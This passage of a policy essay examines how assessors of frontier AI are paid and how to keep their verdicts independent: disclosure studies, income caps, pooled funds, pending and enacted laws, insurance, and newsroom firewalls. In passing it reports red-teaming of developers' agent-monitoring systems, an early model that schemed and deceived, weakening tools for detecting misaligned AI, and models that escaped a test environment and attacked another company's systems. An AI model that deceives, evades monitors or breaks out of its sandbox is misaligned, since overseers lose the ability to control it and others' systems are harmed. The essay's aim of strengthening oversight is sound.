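METR has also found faults that developers have good reason to want to know about. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and discovered several new weaknesses. In October a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee did the same at OpenAI, with similar results. A company benefits from accurate results here because it can fix the weaknesses before a criminal or a misbehaving model exploits them. Its willingness to allow these tests is therefore weak evidence of how it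 would treat a finding that threatened a launch.

### Bad news from paid assessors

Assessors who charge developers have also delivered harsh verdicts. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, the report it published with the model in May 2025, included a warning from Apollo Research. Apollo had tested an early version and advised against releasing it, even for use inside the company, because it schemed and deceived so often. This seems harsher than the review a year later in which METR found fault with an argument but accepted its conclusion.

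Anthropic chose to publish the warning, but by then it could say it had fixed a fault in the version Apollo tested. The finding therefore made the model look dangerous but also made the company look careful. Apollo had also tested the model in extreme situations, so the results gave little idea of how often it would deceive ordinary users. Still, Apollo advised a client not to release its product, which an assessor interested only in its next fee would have been very unlikely to do.

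In another example, Epoch AI published a low score for o3 after OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Hobbhahn has also given the industry unwelcome news in public. In September 2026 he told the US Senate that tools for detecting misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, were getting worse, according to Apollo Research.

These cases show that paid assessors don't always stay silent, but they can't show whether paid or unpaid assessors are more honest. Apollo and METR examine different things on different terms, and only their published findings can be compared. A fair comparison would need a list of every assessment that developers commissioned or allowed, including those that a company ended early or kept private. It would also need several assessors, some paid and some unpaid, to examine the same model with the same access. Developers could arrange such a test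 now, since METR and Apollo have worked with the same companies.

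## Which ways of paying would keep the verdict free of the payer?

Developers can pay for scrutiny without controlling it if someone else chooses the assessor and decides what to publish. Most proposed reforms, and the main laws so far, leave the choice of assessor to the developer.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of conflicts | Developer | Developer | Depends on the contract |
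| Limit on income from one client | Developer | Developer, up to the limit | Depends on the contract |
| Rotation and cooling-off periods | Developer, among those still eligible | Developer | Depends on the contract |
| Pooled levy with random assignment | A fund, by lot | All developers | The fund, and the public if the rules say so |
| Public funding | Government | Taxpayers, or developers through compulsory fees | Government, and the public if it publishes |
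| Philanthropy | Donors choose whom to support, but the developer grants access | Donors | Depends on the terms of access |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurer, which the developer has chosen | Developer, through its premium | Insurer |

### Saying who paid

Disclosing a conflict of interest is the easiest remedy, but it can make advice more biased. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of a jar of coins after a brief look from a distance, with advice from others who had examined it closely. Advisers who were paid more when the estimate was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who were paid more when the estimate was high suggested about $20 when the estimators didn't know about this incentive, and about $24 when they did.

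Estimators who knew about the conflict did discount the advice, but not by enough to cancel the extra exaggeration, and they earned less than estimators who didn't know about it. Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers may exaggerate more because they expect people to discount what they say, and that they may feel entitled to exaggerate once they have given fair warning.

Later experiments found that the effect of disclosure depends on what people can do with the information. Church and Kuang (2009) reported in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* that disclosure reduced bias when people could punish advisers who misled them. Ismayilov and Potters (2013) reported in *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts Nor Helps* that disclosure made no difference. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers decide whether to accept a conflict of interest.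 Advisers who would have to disclose the conflict turned it down more often, apparently because they wanted to be able to say they had none.

Disclosure is therefore more promising for discouraging conflicts of interest than for helping readers correct for them. A reader who learns that OpenAI paid for a report still doesn't know how far to adjust its conclusions.

Assessors have also begun to write their own standards. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation groups, released the AEF-1 standard at its launch event in late 2025, which Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* advertised. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for an assessor's independence from the developer, access to the system and openness about the assessment. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the forum has since endorsed assessments inside developers' offices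 and outlined conditions for their credibility. A shared standard helps because a developer that dislikes one group's terms can't avoid them by hiring another group that has adopted the same ones. But the standard is voluntary, so the developer can still hire an assessor that hasn't adopted it.

### Limits on income, time and job changes

Capping the share of income an assessor may take from one client makes the assessor less dependent on each client. Under a 15% cap, an assessor needs at least seven clients, and one that charges $600,000 for an audit needs total income of at least $4 million. The research on magazines gives some support for caps, since the publications that favoured fund companies relied on them for much more of their advertising than the newspapers that did not favour them.

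A specialist assessor would struggle to meet such a cap because there are so few frontier developers. If it had three of them as clients, each at the 15% limit, it would have to find the other 55% of its income elsewhere, perhaps from hospitals or banks that use AI. A large consultancy would meet the cap easily. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* reports that Anthropic has partnered with Accenture to set up a full evaluation practice. Anthropic's fees could be a tiny share of Accenture's revenue but most of the evaluation team's, so a useful cap would have to apply to the team as well as the firm.

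Rotation limits how long an assessor can keep a client. An assessor that makes $1 million a year from a developer, and hopes to keep the work for ten years, has $9 million of future profit at stake when it writes its first report. If the rules limit it to three years, it has $2 million at stake in the first year and nothing in the last. The next assessor may also find what the previous one missed.

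The evidence from Gujarat on rotating auditors is discouraging, because auditors already had to leave a plant after three years and still invented readings. Rotation does not help if the developer can choose a lenient successor. It also loses knowledge, since each new team has to learn how a complicated company works. Tech Policy Press nevertheless recommends rotation, in line with the rules for companies listed in Britain, as one part of a larger scheme.

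Cooling-off periods restrict people who move between developers and auditors. California will soon bar an auditor from assigning anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the developer within the previous 12 months. That keeps people from auditing their own work, but an assessor who hopes to work for Anthropic next year still has a reason to be agreeable this year. Charnock and colleagues suggest contractual cooling-off periods mainly to protect developers' secrets, but a ban on joining the company afterwards would also protect independence. It would also make assessor jobs, which already pay less than jobs at the developers, even harder to fill.

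### A common fund

Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie published the most detailed plan for taking the choice of assessor away from developers in Tech Policy Press in 2025. They propose that the leading companies each pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. At the time, that came to roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. At the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate, $10 million would buy at least 16 basic audits.

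Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit to run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. They would set minimum qualifications for assessors, give them a protected way to report interference, and penalise companies that retaliate.

Pooling weakens the link between a harsh report and the assessor's income. An assessor that offends its only client might lose a contract worth $2 million a year. If the same developer stopped paying $2 million a year into a fund that supported ten assessors equally, the assessor would lose $200,000 a year, or nothing if the law made contributions compulsory.

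The Gujarat experiment provides the best evidence for this approach, though not for central payment on its own. A fund for AI could copy its random assignment by drawing lots among qualified assessors. This would work less well for specialised subjects. If only two groups can test whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon, a developer will know both well, and a draw will make little difference.

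A voluntary fund is also vulnerable to pressure from all its contributors at once. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, should start the fund. Even developers that compete with one another share an interest in assessors who ask for few documents and finish on time. They could get such assessors by influencing which qualifications the fund requires, without choosing the assessors themselves.

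*Key Institutional Considerations* also proposes separating payment from evaluation. It treats collecting the money, allocating it, selecting assessors and paying them as distinct tasks, which would make it harder for one body to favour an assessor. Two of the paper's four contributors work for Humane Intelligence, an evaluation company that could receive money from such a system.

### Taxpayers, fees and donors

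Government can pay assessors from taxes or from fees charged to the industry. In the United States, for example, national banks pay compulsory fees to the agency that supervises them, and the agency decides which examiners to send.

But a bank could still choose its regulator by changing its legal charter. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which was funded by fees from the firms it supervised and so had a reason to attract them. The same problem would arise if a developer could choose between a strict state and a lenient one.

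Public bodies can also be captured even when they don't depend on fees. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) studied American banks that federal and state supervisors examined alternately on a fixed schedule. Federal supervisors lowered the banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did. Since both groups examined the same banks, differences between banks can't explain the gap. The researchers found no evidence that state examiners were hoping for jobs at the banks. State supervisors seem to have given more weight to the local economy, which a tough rating might hurt.

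A government that wants data centres, or wants its country to lead in AI, could be lenient for a similar reason. A national assessor would be more credible with a fixed budget, a duty to publish and a director whom ministers could not easily dismiss. The study also suggests having assessors from two governments examine the same developer and compare their reports as a check.

Donors can pay for scrutiny that neither companies nor governments want, and several of the most critical findings about developers have come from donor-funded groups. But donors can stop giving at any time, and the people who care enough about AI to fund its critics often own shares in AI companies. An assessor can reduce the first risk by building enough reserves to survive a year or two without its largest donor. It can reduce the conflict of interest by publishing the size of each donation and the donor's holdings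 in developers, though neither step gives it a right to see unreleased models.

### What the law requires

None of the laws and codes below takes the choice of assessor away from the developer.

| Law or code | Position in December 2026 | Who must undergo assessment | Who chooses and pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed, with audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers, every year | The developer |
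| FRONTIER Act | Bill before Congress | Large developers, with extra duties for very large ones | The developer, from licensed organisations in the case of the extra duties |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed | Nobody | A developer that wants an audit |
| Connecticut pilot | Enacted | Nobody, but certification helps in court | Typically the developer, from up to five approved organisations |
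| EU Code of Practice | In use | Signatories whose models pose systemic risks | The company appoints, and the code creates no separate source of payment |

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor must have relevant expertise but does not need a licence. The audit report must describe any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days.

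The Illinois law forbids a developer and its auditor to have a "financial interest" in each other, but does not define the phrase. It clearly covers shares, but it is less clear whether it covers an auditor that also sells software to the developer, as Apollo could. The audit provision also sets no limit on how many years a developer may keep the same auditor.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, sponsored the federal bill, which went to two House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) repeats much of the Illinois audit requirement, including the ban on paying by result. It adds a second requirement for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to hire an independent verification organisation,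 a private body that the government licenses to judge whether developers control catastrophic risks adequately.

The bill has stronger rules than the Illinois law on who sees the result. At least every six months, the verifier would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. Officials could demand the unredacted version and review redactions they thought too broad. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

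The bill is weaker on payment. Its section on verifiers does not repeat the ban on paying by result, and instead requires the Commerce Department to write rules on conflicts of interest and funding. Those rules could set caps, require rotation or even assign verifiers, or they could do very little. The bill also requires an annual report to Congress on whether verifiers are independent of the industry.

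The federal bill would stop states from imposing their own duties on audits and verification, and it names the Illinois law as one it would override, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Illinois could then no longer fix a weakness in the federal rules by adding a stricter rule of its own.

California regulates AI auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. From 2029, an organisation must register before carrying out the audits the laws cover. It may not audit where a financial or business interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, or review its own earlier work. SB 813 adds a voluntary state credential for verification organisations.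 Nine days after signing the bills, Newsom ordered officials to bring some deadlines forward by about a year.

Connecticut's law, HB 5222, lets the state approve up to five verification organisations in a multi-year pilot. A certificate would help a company defend itself in court but would not make it immune. Developers therefore have a reason to want a certificate, but not necessarily from a strict verifier.

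Signatories to the EU's code, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, agree to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate their models. A company can do without them if it has already shown that a similar model is safe enough, or if it searches early and finds nobody qualified. Since the company does the searching, the second exception will be easier to use while assessors are scarce. Signatories also agree to give some outside evaluators free access after release. That access is still a benefit from the developer, but a company that has promised it to outsiders in general can't as easily use it to reward a friendly evaluator.

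### Evaluators inside the companies

In November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation that would require outside testing and place evaluators inside frontier developers. California may do something similar, since Newsom's order also considers placing verification organisations in developers' offices. A legal duty would fix the main weakness of METR's arrangement at Anthropic, which is that Anthropic can end it. But the evaluators could still owe their jobs to the company, so legislators would have to decide separately who selects them and who pays their salaries.

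Working on site doesn't guarantee enough access either. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI after the company's models broke out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. The investigators also had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

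Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months. The developer could remove sensitive information but not unwelcome conclusions, and the evaluators would say whether a redaction affected their findings. The developer would also have to publish a plan for dealing with the evaluators' recommendations. Regardless of who pays the evaluators, these terms would give the public more of what they learn.

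### Would developers be hiring their own referees?

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay by the legal research group LawAI (Institute for Law & AI), makes the main case against verification organisations as legislators have designed them. It accepts that private experts may understand AI better than legislators and keep standards more up to date. But it objects that developers would usually select and pay the organisations that certify them, giving those organisations a financial reason to be lenient. The essay predates Newsom's signing of SB 813 and says the bill had failed, but the objection applies to the version he signed, which leaves that choice to developers.

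Competition could make this worse. Supporters want many licensed verifiers to compete on quality, but developers might choose the cheapest or the most accommodating. Credit ratings became less informative as a third agency gained market share, which is a reason not to rely on competition alone.

Fathom, the nonprofit that wrote model legislation for verification organisations, would not let developers write the rules. In its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, government sets the safety outcomes and a separate, licensed body tests whether a system achieves them. A verifier could not please a client by lowering the standard, though it could still interpret ambiguous evidence generously. Fathom itself takes no money from corporations and relies on philanthropists, so it could not accept a gift from Anthropic but could accept one from someone whose fortune is in Anthropic's shares.

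Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* admits that the AI assurance profession is not ready, that it has no equivalent of accountants' detailed independence rules, and that many evaluators do business with companies they might evaluate. It quotes Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN, who expects that people will always doubt the impartiality of a "pay-for-play business". His answer is accreditation, in which another body checks the verifiers. Fathom also wants a code of conduct, shared standards and clearer rules on who is liable when a certified system causes harm.

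Another supporter's argument, in Fortune (2026), compares AI with other dangerous industries. Boeing does not decide alone whether its aircraft may fly, drug companies do not approve their own drugs, and public companies do not certify their own accounts. However, government agencies make the final decision on aircraft and drugs, while public companies choose and pay their auditors. Accounting therefore supports the case for private verifiers only if they face oversight and legal liability similar to those accountants face.

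*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner article by a Fathom employee, compares verification to a crash test, not to an audit of whether a company kept its promises. An auditor who only checks compliance will give a clean report to a company that keeps every promise in a weak safety policy. But a crash test has an agreed speed, a wall and a dummy. Nobody has an equally settled test for whether an AI agent might escape control, so a verifier would have much more room for judgement than the comparison implies.

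The dispute depends largely on whether verifiers would fear losing their licence more than losing a client. If a verifier's contract with a developer is worth $5 million and its licence is worth $20 million, lying to keep the contract is profitable unless the chance of losing the licence is above 25%. Officials may hesitate to revoke licences when there are few verifiers. If Connecticut approved five and then removed one, it would lose a fifth of its capacity.

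The federal bill tries to make the threat credible by requiring officials to revoke a verifier's licence if a model it had verified failed to keep catastrophic risks at an acceptable level. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate remedy, which the developer then failed to carry out. This would give the verifier a financial reason to report faults. Officials could also order a second assessment to check the first, much as engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' readings. That check would be weaker if the developer also chose the second assessor.

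But the same bill would protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Supporters reasonably worry that unlimited liability would drive small assessors out of the market, since one disaster could cost more than they would earn in a century. Still, immunity removes one of the pressures that help keep accountants honest. Capping damages at several years of a verifier's fees would keep some of that pressure without threatening the verifier with certain ruin.

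### Making insurers pay for mistakes

LawAI would require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that ignored a serious danger would have to pay if the danger led to harm, whereas a verifier that made the same mistake would keep its fee. The insurer would therefore have a reason to inspect the developer carefully, charge more for dangerous practices and refuse to cover the worst.

Insurers may sometimes care more about safety than their customers do. LawAI gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which protects the neighbours as well as the owner. The owner has little reason to pay for the neighbours' protection, but an insurer that covers the whole street benefits from that too. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) discusses extending this to AI by making developers share liability for one another's catastrophic failures. Developers might then insure themselves jointly, as many large American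 law firms do, and each would have a reason to watch the others. Competitors are well placed to recognise bad practice, but companies that share liability would also want to keep embarrassing discoveries quiet.

The main difficulty with insurance is pricing disasters that have never happened. If an AI catastrophe would cost $10 billion, the expected loss is $10 million a year if the annual chance is 1 in 1,000, but $1 million if it is 1 in 10,000. Ten years without a catastrophe would hardly help an insurer tell which estimate is right, because the chance of that is 99% in the first case and 99.9% in the second. Developers would look for the lowest premium, so the insurer that underestimated the danger most would tend to win the business.

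Insurers also can't lose more money than they have. If an insurer could pay only $1 billion towards that $10 billion catastrophe, it would ignore the other $9 billion when deciding how much to spend on prevention. If the catastrophe had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, a measure that halved the risk would save the public $5 million a year on average but the insurer only $500,000. An insurer would therefore inspect carefully for frequent harms that cost millions, but less carefully for harms that could bankrupt it.

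Insurers are already writing exclusions for AI into their policies. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes a federal database of AI incidents to supply the missing figures, and government support for catastrophes too large for private insurers, modelled on the American system for nuclear accidents. Government support would make cover available, but it would also reduce the insurer's own stake in preventing the worst outcomes. CSIS also favours licensing verification organisations, so it treats insurance and verification as complementary. An insurer could hire a verifier to inspect its customer, and the verifier would then answer to a company that loses money if a fault is missed.

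Even accurate insurers would leave the public partly uninformed, because they assess dangers to set a price and have little reason to publish what they find. A sudden rise in a developer's premium would be a useful warning only if the law required the developer to disclose it. A compulsory insurance law would also need to require publication of the inspection reports for them to serve as third-party scrutiny.

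### Options for newsrooms and researchers

Journalists and academics don't need a licence or a fixed client, so they can spread their income more easily than assessors can. A newsroom could limit what it takes from any one developer and from the AI industry as a whole. The industry-wide limit matters when a story threatens every developer. Both limits should also cover foundations whose money comes from AI shares, because a newsroom that swapped OpenAI's money for Coefficient Giving's would still depend on one funder with an interest in the subject.

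Passing money through an intermediary such as Lenfest protects newsrooms better if the intermediary has several funders. A programme funded by ten companies and foundations could survive the loss of any one of them.

The Health Effects Institute in Boston, which funds research on air pollution, is a good model. Its core funding comes in roughly equal parts from carmakers and the US Environmental Protection Agency, which regulates them. Its board and scientific committees are independent of both, and it publishes its results whichever side they favour. In the 1990s, industry challenged two large studies that linked fine particles in the air to early deaths, and the institute arranged for other scientists to reanalyse the data. Their reanalysis, which carmakers had helped pay for and could not easily dismiss, largely confirmed the original findings in 2000.

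A board of scientists is not enough to keep research independent of its funders. The Council for Tobacco Research, which American tobacco companies funded, also had such a board, but the industry's lawyers selected "special projects" that bypassed it. The two cases suggest that a fund for AI research should have contributors with opposing interests and should not let any of them pay separately for a project they favour. Developers, governments and foundations could all contribute, and a board that no single one of them appoints could choose the research questions.

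Such a fund would also have to negotiate access to data. The academics who studied Facebook during the 2020 election took no money from Meta but still depended on its staff. A developer contributing to the fund could promise the same access to every researcher the board approved, so that it could not reserve the best data for researchers it favored.

A firewall keeps the people who raise the money from influencing the people who do the work. In a newsroom, the business side would negotiate with developers, and editors would decide what to publish without consulting the business side. This would stop direct orders but not friendly contact, which may have been how advertisers won recommendations in personal-finance magazines. A stricter firewall would let a funder's executives meet the reporters who cover it only for interviews, and would bar anyone who negotiates with the funder from editing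 stories about it. A university could likewise keep its fundraisers out of decisions about appointments and publication.

The timing of payments can strengthen a firewall. If a developer promises a newsroom $1 million a year for five years, a damaging story after the first payment puts $4 million at risk. If the developer pays everything at the start and cannot ask for it back, the newsroom has no promised money to lose. Editors may still hope for another grant, so to remove that pressure too, the funder could announce at the start that it will not renew.
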